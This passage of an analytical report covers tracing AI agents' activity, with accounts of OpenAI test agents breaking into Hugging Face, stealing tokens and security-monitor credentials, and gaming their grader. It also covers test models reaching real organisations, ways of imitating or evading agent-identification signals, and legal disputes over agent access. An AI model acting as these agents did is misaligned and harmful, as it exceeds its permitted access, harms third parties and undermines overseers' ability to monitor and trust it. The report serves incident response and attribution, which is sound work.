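Accounts of the companies' first contact differ. Reuters' sources put it on or around 20 July, while OpenAI's report records the customer enquiry on 17 July. Both dates can be right if the sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's story contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were.

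The companies' first descriptions of the intrusion also seemed to conflict. The Record noticed that OpenAI's began with stolen credentials and Hugging Face's with a malicious dataset. The later technical report reconciles them. The agents used stolen logins before they published the dataset, and each company had started its account with the part it could see.

### Accounts and machines that looked like the source

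The agents rarely appeared in anyone's logs as OpenAI. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) listed four accounts on four outside services that the agents had entered. The agents used one account to relay traffic and prepare files and another to store data, and only read data from the other two. They also used public text-sharing and website-screenshot services, which they did not break into.

| Trace | Whom it seemed to implicate | How it came about |
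|---|---|---|
| Uploads from ordinary Hugging Face accounts | The account holders | The agents had found the holders' access tokens online |
| Attacks from a sandbox at Modal, a cloud company | Modal or its customer | The customer had left the sandbox open to anyone |
| Stolen data in an account at a service OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | The account's owner | The agents had found a leaked password or key for it |
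| The name of OpenAI's package server | OpenAI, as the source or as another victim | The agents had taken over the server and sent requests through it |

Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that the agent exploited code written by a customer and that Modal's platform was not compromised. OpenAI's report gives the same account. Someone who traced the attack to Modal could have asked the company for the customer's name, but the customer had not sent the attack either and had at most been careless.

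The same sandbox later became one of the best sources of evidence. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline of 27 July, reconstructs the intrusion in detail. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken from 9 to 13 July by combining its own logs with logs the agents had left in the sandbox. A defender who simply blocks or reports such a machine may therefore lose the evidence on it.

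An SC Media article sponsored by a threat-intelligence company adds a record that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had made. The company's monitoring found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools, results and stolen files. It listed 544 items and retrieved 510. The items cover about eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted roughly 108 hours. The sponsor has an interest in showing that such monitoring works, but the item counts and upload times are specific enough for Hugging Face to check. Files like these can show what agents did almost command by command, but they identify the operator only if something in them names it.

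### Records that could have closed the gap sooner

The companies had a chance to connect their evidence on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer. Hugging Face's disclosure the day before had included no server names, network addresses or account names that readers could look up in their own logs. Publishing such details can expose innocent people, here the owners of the stolen accounts, and warn an attacker. A private exchange between the two security teams would have avoided most of this risk. If Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's server or of the storage account, sharing it would probably have been enough to make the connection.

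The three days mattered because the agents were still working inside OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face was over. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and Axios reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI could have prevented this if it had recognised its agents on 17 July and stopped the tests.

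OpenAI could also have found the answer without Hugging Face's help. In reasoning that OpenAI later published, one agent wrote "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and called this arguably unauthorised. A search of the transcripts for Hugging Face's name would have returned many harmless results, because AI researchers use the site constantly. Limiting the search to tests that were supposed to have no internet access would have removed most of them. But OpenAI had no reason to run such a search until it suspected its own agents.

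A simpler record would have been a list of active tests, the systems each one could touch and the outside addresses its traffic reached. Responders could have checked the June scan against it and searched it for Hugging Face on 17 July. Compiling the list would have been harder than it sounds, because OpenAI had given many workloads the same login for the package server, and responders could not tell from the login alone which run had made a request. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads after the July outage.

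The transcripts were also the only good evidence of purpose. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent was trying to cheat on its evaluation and had inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reached a more precise conclusion from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Forlini reports their finding that the agents could already produce the answers, spent most of their effort convincing the automatic grader that they had obtained them honestly, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

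OpenAI's account supports this, and OpenAI also says its grader did not make the check the agents were worried about. From outside, stealing answers and studying the grader would have looked much the same. The transcripts are also limited as evidence, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to cover only 7 to 13 July and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect everything that led to its actions. The written reasoning does show that some agents recognised the question of permission. One held back from harming real infrastructure until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Only Hugging Face was entitled to give that permission.

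### Earlier activity that outsiders found

After the July incident, outside researchers knew how OpenAI's agents behaved and began to recognise them elsewhere. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the May activity was part of the July break-in.

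OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its technical report describes an agent using someone's exposed token that day to look for a missing file. The researchers said the probing appeared to go further. OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face of Wiedermann-Moeller's findings.

The agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. According to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's employees realised this only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered it. An outsider with a good description of an agent's habits can thus recognise its activity sooner than the vendor that holds the logs. Identifying an agent this way becomes less reliable once its habits are public, because an intruder can copy them. Hegel's judgement carries more weight because OpenAI acknowledged the activity on 13 May.

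### Real targets in Irregular's simulated exercises

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to examine their own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test environment belonged to Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds that models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them.

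Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was unintentionally available in a few cases and that some models took offensive action in the real world. Semafor quotes the company as insisting that this was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", which is fair on the published evidence. BTW Media's *Anthropic says Claude models breached three organisations during cyber tests* attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and says the models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login.

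OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed network, and at least some of them knew they were attacking a real company. By contrast, Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and that they treated the real systems they met as part of the exercise. In one of OpenAI's tests with Irregular, a made-up target had the same name as a real website. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model attacked the real site by mistake.

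Here the agents had permission to attack a target, but the target did not exist, and its name led them to someone else's website. Their transcripts would look like an honest attempt at an authorised exercise, but the website's owner, who had agreed to nothing, would correctly see a break-in. A record of the instructions can therefore show that an agent had no bad intent even though its access was unauthorised. To find the mistake, an investigator would have to compare the target named in the test with the system that received the traffic.

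The source would have been harder to trace because Anthropic chose the targets and Irregular ran the machines. A victim who followed the network addresses would probably have arrived at Irregular or its hosting provider, while Anthropic held the transcripts that explained the purpose. In two of the three cases, the organisations had not noticed the access until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic's search shows that even a vendor can overlook its own agents' activity. The company scanned 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents in six of them. In a later assessment, it reported a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The scan used AI agents to search the material and had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while preparing material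 for METR.

By July, vendors' tests had been reaching real systems for at least six months without the vendors knowing. If the vendors had found and published these cases earlier, Hugging Face would have had reason to consider a vendor's runaway test as a possible explanation, and to ask the large AI companies whether they recognised the server and account names in its logs.

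## Weighing the signals

The clues in Hugging Face's logs pointed in different directions, some towards criminals and some towards somebody's test. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, gives an observer a way to work out how far each clue should change an opinion. For two competing explanations the rule is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the new signal, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is under one explanation than under the other. If intruders read browser passwords in 60% of their sessions and ordinary agents do so in 1%, the ratio is 60. A signal that is equally common under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it looks.

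*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the rule with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 99, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 101, so the patient has roughly a 1% chance of being ill. People who forget how rare the disease is guess far higher, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

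Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that logs a million entries a day, 20 of them caused by intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless entries, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The rate of false alarms therefore matters far more than the share of intrusions caught.

Real alerts are just as lopsided. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. About 0.01% belonged to successful attacks, close to Fishbein's share for alerts involving AI. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were "benign triggers", meaning the alert correctly detected an event that had a legitimate explanation. The centre runs an open research network, so these shares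 would not apply to a company's laptops. But the security staff in a study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers.

Many alarms from coding agents are of this type, since the agent did read the passwords. An analyst needs to know why, and there are usually more than two possible reasons.

### One alert, worked through with invented numbers

The rule extends to any number of explanations, as long as they don't overlap and the list is complete. The observer multiplies each explanation's starting share by the probability of the signal under it, then divides each product by the sum of them all. For explanations A₁ to Aₙ and a signal B:

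P(Aᵢ | B) = P(Aᵢ) × P(B | Aᵢ) ÷ [P(A₁) × P(B | A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) × P(B | Aₙ)]

The figures in this example are invented. A company's coding agents run 10,000 sessions a month. In 9,900 ordinary sessions, the agent does its user's work. In 45, the security team uses the agent for an authorised test, in another 45 a company monitoring script runs under the agent, and in 10 an attacker is steering it. Endpoint detection raises an alert because a process under one agent has read the browser's saved passwords. Such reads occur in 1% of ordinary sessions, 40% of tests, 20% of monitored sessions and 60% of attacks.

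In a month, ordinary agents would cause 99 such alerts, tests 18, monitoring 9 and attackers 6, for a total of 132. Attackers would therefore cause 4.5% of the alerts. An alert makes an attack about 45 times as probable as before, but an attack is still improbable, because ordinary agents are so numerous that they cause most of the alerts even though they rarely read passwords.

Three more signals follow. The laptop connects to a server that nobody recognises. The analyst checks the register of tests and the list of approved monitoring tools, and neither mentions the laptop. Then the analyst calls the developer on the number in the staff directory, and the developer denies asking for anything that involved a login. Each cell below gives the probability of the signal under that explanation and, after the arrow, the explanation's new share.

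| Signal | Ordinary agent | Authorised test | Company monitoring | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 99% | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0.1% |
| Password alert | 1% → 75.0% | 40% → 13.6% | 20% → 6.8% | 60% → 4.5% |
| Unknown server | 10% → 30.3% | 60% → 33.0% | 80% → 22.0% | 80% → 14.7% |
| No entry in the registers | 100% → 60.0% | 10% → 6.5% | 10% → 4.4% | 100% → 29.1% |
| Developer's denial | 10% → 13.8% | 90% → 13.6% | 90% → 9.0% | 95% → 63.6% |

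The missing register entry doubles the attacker's share of cases because it nearly rules out the test and the monitoring. Those two remain possible only because some exercises are covert and some staff forget to register their tools. The missing entry doesn't help distinguish an attacker from an ordinary agent, since neither would be registered. The denial is strong evidence of an attack, but developers don't always know that an add-on opens their saved logins, so an ordinary agent remains possible. After four signals, more than a third of such cases would still be innocent.

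The developer could also have confirmed a login test. If developers give that answer in 90% of ordinary cases, 10% of tests and monitored sessions, and 5% of attacks, the probability of an attack falls from 29.1% to about 3%. Some risk remains because an attacker can hijack an agent during a genuine login test.

The result depends heavily on the starting shares. In the next table, only the number of attacks changes, along with the number of ordinary sessions needed to keep the total at 10,000.

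| Attacks per 10,000 sessions | Attacker's share after the password alert | After all four signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 63.6% |
| 100 | 32.4% | 94.6% |

Analysts should state their starting shares, because two analysts who agree about every signal could still disagree about the case if those shares differ. A company can estimate the shares from its own records of agents, tests and past alerts, and should raise the attacker's share when it learns, for example, that a poisoned package has reached its developers. *Honing Cyber Attribution* recommends something similar for attacks between states. To reduce false accusations, investigators would first narrow the suspects to states with the capacity and the incentive to use outside hackers, and then examine the technical evidence.

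An explanation assigned zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, because multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. Hugging Face considered a hostile operator but not a vendor's runaway test, so no clue in its log could raise the probability of the true explanation until somebody added it to the list. An analyst can guard against this by reserving a small probability for "something else" and looking for new explanations when none of the listed ones fits the signals well.

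### Counting one event several times

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each new signal adds information beyond the earlier ones. In the Sophos data, Codex triggered a series of blocks as it tried one command after another to download Python. Suppose one such block is five times as common under an attack, and the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 200. One block raises the probability of an attack to 2.4%. An analyst who treats four blocks as independent multiplies the odds by 5 four times, a factor of 625, and gets 76%. But after the first block, any program that keeps trying is likely to trigger more, whoever runs it, so the later blocks have ratios close to 1.

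Large volumes of alerts make this error worse. In one intrusion that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, a captured server made 1,069 login attempts and set off 1,069 alerts. If each alert favoured some explanation by a ratio of only 1.01, multiplying the ratios would give about 42,000. An analyst should judge the whole burst as a single event.

The worked example contains a less obvious version of the same problem. The 10% for the unknown server has to be the share among ordinary sessions that have already raised the password alert. An agent that opens saved logins is probably about to connect somewhere, so 10% may be too low. If the right figure were 40%, the attacker's final share would be 45% instead of 63.6%.

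### Trusting a signal after attackers have copied it

A likelihood ratio describes how agents and impostors behaved when it was measured. Suppose 95% of a vendor's genuine agents and 1% of impostors show a pattern of requests, so the pattern favours the genuine agent by 95 to 1. With even prior odds, a site that sees the pattern can be 99% confident that the agent is genuine. If 60% of impostors then learn to imitate it, the ratio drops to about 1.6 and the confidence to 61%. A site that still uses the old ratio will admit many impostors, as sites that exempted crawlers by name have found.

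Chocron and colleagues measured such a decline in a method they propose for tracing an agent to its account. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asks the vendor to search its logs from a short period around that moment. A made-up reference code is enough if the operator is careless. If the operator filters the agent's input, the authority instead uses several ordinary properties of the text, such as tone or topic, chosen secretly from a longer list.

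In tests on synthetic conversations, the vendor's detector flagged any conversation with at least three of five planted properties. It flagged 96.4% of marked conversations and 1.5% of unmarked ones, so a marked conversation was about 64 times as likely to be flagged. When an adversary knew the list of properties and rewrote every one it noticed, the detector flagged only 19.2% of marked conversations, and the ratio fell to about 13. The lack of a match does little to clear an account in that case, because the detector misses 81% of marked conversations.

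Even the ratio of 64 has to be combined with a prior probability. If 10,000 conversations took place during the search period, about 150 unrelated ones would match alongside the right one. A stricter setting, with nine planted properties and six required, would leave about 20. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for staff to review, and say that the threshold should fit the consequences of a false match. Evasion also deprives the agent of information. In a test with nine properties, the rewriting removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages the agent received.

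### Clues that intruders plant

Investigators of cyberattacks have dealt with imitation for much longer. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of reducing uncertainty, which fits the arithmetic above. They reject the common view that it is a technical problem that is either solvable or unsolvable and depends mainly on forensic evidence.

A Red Cross blog post (ICRC, 2019) lists traces that attackers leave by accident, such as timestamps, file paths and user names, and warns that these help only if nobody planted them. The Cyrillic messages on the developer's Mac were a trace of this kind. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), a US think tank, a researcher describes how a state can go further by inventing an activist group to claim the attack, or by using malicious software that investigators already associate with someone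 else.

Such tricks work. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015) applied machine learning to a hacking contest in which the true attackers were known, and found that deception accounted for most of the wrong attributions. But according to *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025), investigators identified the Russian military intelligence unit that attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, even though it had planted false clues, partly because it had reused its own infrastructure. Investigators should therefore give more weight to traces that are hard to change than to those an attacker can add with a line of text.

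Analysts often recognise a hacking group by its techniques, which were among the harder traces to fake because copying them took skilled people. AI agents have made this easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed agents running on one AI model to imitate five state-linked groups inside closed training networks. When the agents broke in, between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the imitated group's public profile, but when the defences held, the five imitations looked alike.

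A resemblance to a known group's techniques is now weaker evidence, because an individual with a suitable agent can produce much of it. But Balassone and colleagues go further than their experiment supports when they conclude that agents fundamentally undermine attribution by technique. Profiles of different groups overlap, so a match of 55% to 80% isn't a likelihood ratio. The agents also did not reproduce the groups' custom malware or their methods of covering tracks.

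Some methods from this research do not carry over to agents. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped control, points out that an agent has no ideology or associates to trace. It does have a lineage, made up of the laboratory that built it, its training and the setting where it was deployed. This lineage is easiest to trace early, before the agent acquires its own machines and accounts. The Hugging Face agents had already begun acquiring other people's accounts.

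Non-technical evidence carries over better from attributing state activity to attributing agent activity. *Cyber Attribution*, an interview study with British experts, describes ways to identify false flags by combining non-technical and technical evidence, including through mixed teams and platforms for sharing information. For agents, the non-technical part is more likely to be a test schedule, a contract or a customer record than the political context used for states.

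### Ranking signals by the cost of forging them

The table runs from the cheapest signals to forge to the most expensive.

| Signal | What an impostor needs | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Nothing, since anyone can copy it | The observer |
| Network address | A machine at that address, often rented or hijacked | The observer, though only the address's owner knows the customer |
| Behaviour | A description of it, and an agent that can follow the description | The observer |
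| Signature | A stolen key, or an account with the operator that signs | The observer, who needs the operator's public key |
| Matching records from the operator | False or altered records at another organisation | The vendor, employer or testing company |
| Confirmation through a trusted channel | Control of the channel, or a person willing to lie | The system's owner or the person responsible |

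The order is a rule of thumb. Faking a complete browser fingerprint, for example, can be harder than renting an address. But the order does show the observer's main difficulty, which is that the signals already at hand are easy to fake, and those that are harder to fake require someone else's cooperation.

A trusted channel is one the observer knew about before the incident, such as a number in the staff directory or a contact named in a testing contract. Contact details inside the suspicious traffic don't qualify.

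An operator's admission is usually stronger evidence than a denial. Few organisations falsely admit to a break-in, but an honest one may not know what its own agents are doing, as was true of OpenAI on 17 July. Whoever enquires should therefore give the operator something to search for, and ask what it searched before it answered.

### Contain, preserve, ask, then blame

An observer can act before finishing the calculation. A sensible policy is to compare the harm F of acting when there is no attack with the harm M of failing to act when there is one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds F ÷ (F + M).

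Suppose that pausing an innocent agent does one unit of harm and leaving a password thief alone does 200. Pausing is then justified above a probability of 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%, so the 4.5% after the first alert is already enough. If a false public accusation does 50 units of harm, and waiting a few days to make a true one does 1 because the agent has already stopped, the threshold for accusing is 50 ÷ 51, or 98%, far above the 63.6% reached after all four signals. These harm figures are invented too, but the two thresholds will usually be far apart.

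Containment comes first because it seldom depends on who is responsible. On the laptop, the analyst pauses the agent, cuts the connection to the unknown server and replaces the exposed passwords, whichever of the four explanations is true. Brian Golumbeck of the security company Optiv, quoted in IT Brew, applies the same reasoning to a company's own agents. If one tries to act outside its scope, he says, the company should stop it or require someone to decide whether to allow the step.

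Blocking a popular agent's name on a website also shuts out customers, and isolating a machine can cause harm. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), which the US standards agency NIST has since replaced, describes malicious programs that destroy a computer's data when they detect that their connection has failed. It also warns that identifying the attacking machine can be "time-consuming and futile" and can distract a team from limiting the damage.

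Preserving records comes next, or sometimes at the same time. The 2012 guide recommends taking a snapshot of a suspect system before staff alter it. With an agent, the most urgent steps are to copy the local transcript and ask the vendor to keep its logs. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current guide, recommends that responders protect the integrity and provenance of the data and record their own actions. An analyst who restarts the agent to see what it does should record the restart, or a later investigator may mistake the new activity for the intruder's.

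Letting a suspicious agent continue may reveal who runs it, but the current guide notes that observing an attacker conflicts with recovering quickly. It advises teams to consult their lawyers before diverting an attacker into an isolated environment, because the intruder could reach other systems during the delay. Such a delay is especially risky with agents because they work so fast. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes a compromise in which the defender waits for a set time after a signal before acting on it. For agents, this approach is much better suited to deciding who is to blame than to deciding whether to pause the agent.

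The analyst then asks the likely owners, starting with those who can answer fastest: the user, the testing team, whoever approves monitoring, and the vendor. The current guide also advises organisations that receive such questions to give outsiders a way to report that the organisation's systems are attacking them, and to take those reports seriously. An AI company that tests agents has particular reason to follow this advice.

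Assigning blame is the last step, and both missing an attack and accusing the wrong party can do serious harm. Yang and colleagues mention the retailer Target, whose security staff failed to act on alerts before a major data breach. In their own data, network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks, so a lack of alerts doesn't prove that nothing happened. A false accusation can get an employee fired or send the police after the wrong company. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) adds that an attacker may plant clues to provoke retaliation against someone else.

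An accusation should also go no further than its evidence. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which concerns cyber operations by states, treats whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate findings. Proof of one does not establish the others. On the first day, a victim of the Irregular tests could have said that attacks came from a certain address. Once Anthropic confirmed it, the victim could also have said that a Claude model carried them out. Only the transcripts could have shown whether Anthropic or Irregular deserved to be called an attacker.

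## Permission, disclosure and reporting rules

Someone other than the observer usually holds the evidence that would establish who ran an agent and with whose permission. Laws and contracts sometimes require the holder to publish what they know or report it to an authority. Most of the rules in force in December 2026 predate agents, and under them regulators and courts receive more information than the people whose systems an agent has entered do.

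### Bug-bounty terms and the Cathedral dispute

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation risks prosecution and a lawsuit. Whether the same commands are a crime can therefore depend on the owner's consent. In a bug-bounty programme, a company gives that consent publicly and in advance, inviting strangers to look for flaws, setting rules for the search and paying for what they find.

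Anthropic runs its programme through HackerOne, a company that connects firms with security researchers. Its rules of 7 May 2026 require testers to open accounts with a HackerOne email address and to include a header with their HackerOne user name in their requests. A security team that finds the header in its logs can look up the tester, but it still has to ask the named researcher whether the requests are genuine, because an intruder could copy the header.

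Testers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, may not keep data, and must report any data they reach by accident. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith under these rules, but decides "in our sole determination" whether they did.

In early October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported through the programme that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that human researchers failed for several days before agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software. Inc. Russia, summarising The Washington Post, adds that the researchers spent those days attacking Anthropic's own software before turning to third-party tools. The change of target may therefore explain the success just as well as the use of agents.

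Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details of some customers and partners. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and the company cut off access the same day. If the agents' requests carried the HackerOne header, Anthropic's staff could have linked the alert to the programme. But a header sent to a supplier's server ends up in the supplier's logs, and the supplier may not have invited anyone to test it.

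Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both statements could be true, since a tester can read very little and still leave things out of the report. Published accounts also differ on how far the agents went. TechRadar reports that they accessed meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages, while Inc. Russia reports that they found routes to this data. The rules allow something close to proving that a route exists, but not reading the salaries.

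Outsiders could check this only by comparing the agents' transcripts with the access logs of Anthropic and its suppliers. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. His review supports the claim that the flaws exist but doesn't establish how Cathedral behaved. Both companies also have money at stake, since Cathedral sells security services and has contracts with three federal agencies, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

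Anthropic can invite attacks on its own systems, but it cannot, under any rules it sets, consent for a supplier that runs the software on its own servers. Cathedral has withheld the suppliers' names for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell whose machines the agents entered.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department adopted a charging policy that covers testers without an invitation. It told federal prosecutors to decline cases where someone accessed a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, tried to avoid harm, and used the findings mainly to improve security. The department warned that calling the work research doesn't protect someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owners of the systems. The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue and a state can still prosecute. Because the policy depends on the tester's purpose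 and care, an analyst watching the traffic can't tell whether it applies.

### Amazon, Perplexity and whose permission counts

An online shop may object to an AI agent even when a customer has sent it to use their own account. Before Perplexity released Comet, its AI browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal district court barred the assistant from the store. JOLT Digest, the online commentary of a Harvard law journal, explains that the court distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorisation, and held that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission.

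On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. It therefore did not decide whose permission counts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the process on which the court based its ruling. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions. The user's own computer then makes every request to Amazon. The court treated the assistant as a tool and the customer as the person who entered the site. It also worried that a wider reading of the statute could make ordinary users criminals.

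The ruling is narrow. It concerned a preliminary injunction, so the judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to succeed. They did not decide whether the result would change for an agent that has more autonomy or that contacts a website from the vendor's own servers. They said the case differed from an earlier one in which a company's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. The ruling also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service.

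On 10 September, the appeals court refused Amazon's request to restore the ban, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that the activity of Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If those servers did contact Amazon directly, the reasoning in the August ruling would no longer protect Perplexity.

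Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, reports that at a hearing on 20 November the judge thought at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable. That would fit the August ruling, since an employee who directs the assistant is its user. By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case is still open, and no injunction keeps Comet out of the store.

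Amazon has used its terms of service against another agent, Meta's Muse. In September, it blocked Muse with a notice that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions its customers had accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse and that Meta had declined. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to capture customers' credentials. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords.

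Contract claims can succeed where anti-hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray notes that the data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn over the CFAA, then lost over LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. But the terms were meant to help websites recognise agents, and a website must already have recognised an agent before it can accuse its maker of breaking them. A lawsuit can help, because once a claim survives a motion to dismiss, each side can demand the other's relevant records. Amazon may therefore learn from Perplexity's logs what it could not learn from its own.

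The August reasoning is harder to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents worked from OpenAI's own machines and others they had taken over, not through a customer's browser. But if software cannot be the person who "accesses" a computer, a prosecutor would have to find a human who intended the access, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay in a closed network. A civil negligence claim looks more promising because it requires no intent to break in.

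DeepLearning.AI, the education company behind the newsletter *The Batch*, concludes in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* that "Whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next."

### What software must disclose about reading a device

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires anyone who stores information on a user's device, or gains access to information already there, to inform the user clearly and get consent first. People call it the cookie rule, but it covers any software and any information, personal or not. The two exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested.

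The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, interpreted "access" broadly in guidelines it adopted in October 2024. Under its interpretation, a company gains access to information when it distributes code that makes a device send the information back, even if the code processes it locally first. Much vendor telemetry and many anti-abuse checks would therefore count as access.

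The directive contains no exception for preventing fraud. The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. That can justify handling personal data a company already holds, but it doesn't replace the consent needed to take information from the device. In a 2012 opinion, the regulators' previous joint body accepted a narrow security exception for cookies that detect repeated failed logins, because they protect the service the user asked for. If a cookie serves several purposes, each has to qualify separately.

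Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further, listing preventing or detecting fraud in connection with the requested service as an example of what can be strictly necessary. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an exception for maintaining the security of a service the user has requested. A vendor could try to use such wording to justify checking for resellers, though a reseller threatens the vendor's business more than the user's security.

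The marker in Claude Code fits the current exceptions poorly. The program needed the gateway address to send its requests, and it could use the time zone to write the correct date. But it also used both to signal a possible reseller, and that use would have to qualify for an exception separately. Claude Code worked without the signal from the next version on, so the signal was hardly necessary for the service. This argument rests on the rules' wording, and a regulator could disagree. Even if consent was required, Anthropic would have had to disclose only what the program read and why, not its list of domains.

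The GDPR also lets individuals ask a vendor for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, and the vendor normally has a month to reply. A marker linked to a named account would probably count as personal data, so a European user could have asked Anthropic whether it had stored one. The vendor may withhold some details to protect trade secrets or other people. An analyst can't use this right to investigate someone else's agent.

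The United States has no general equivalent of the European device rule, so users rely more on wiretapping and privacy laws after the event. On 27 November 2026, two Californians sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet kept sending the company the full address of every page they visited after they had turned this tracking off. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that the complaint also alleges that device and visitor identifiers were transferred, and that Perplexity had filed no response by 30 November. The claims are untested, but they resemble cereblab's measurements, which showed that a privacy setting in Grok Build did not stop uploads. In 2025, a jury in a similar case ordered Google to pay $425.7 million, and Google has appealed, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*.

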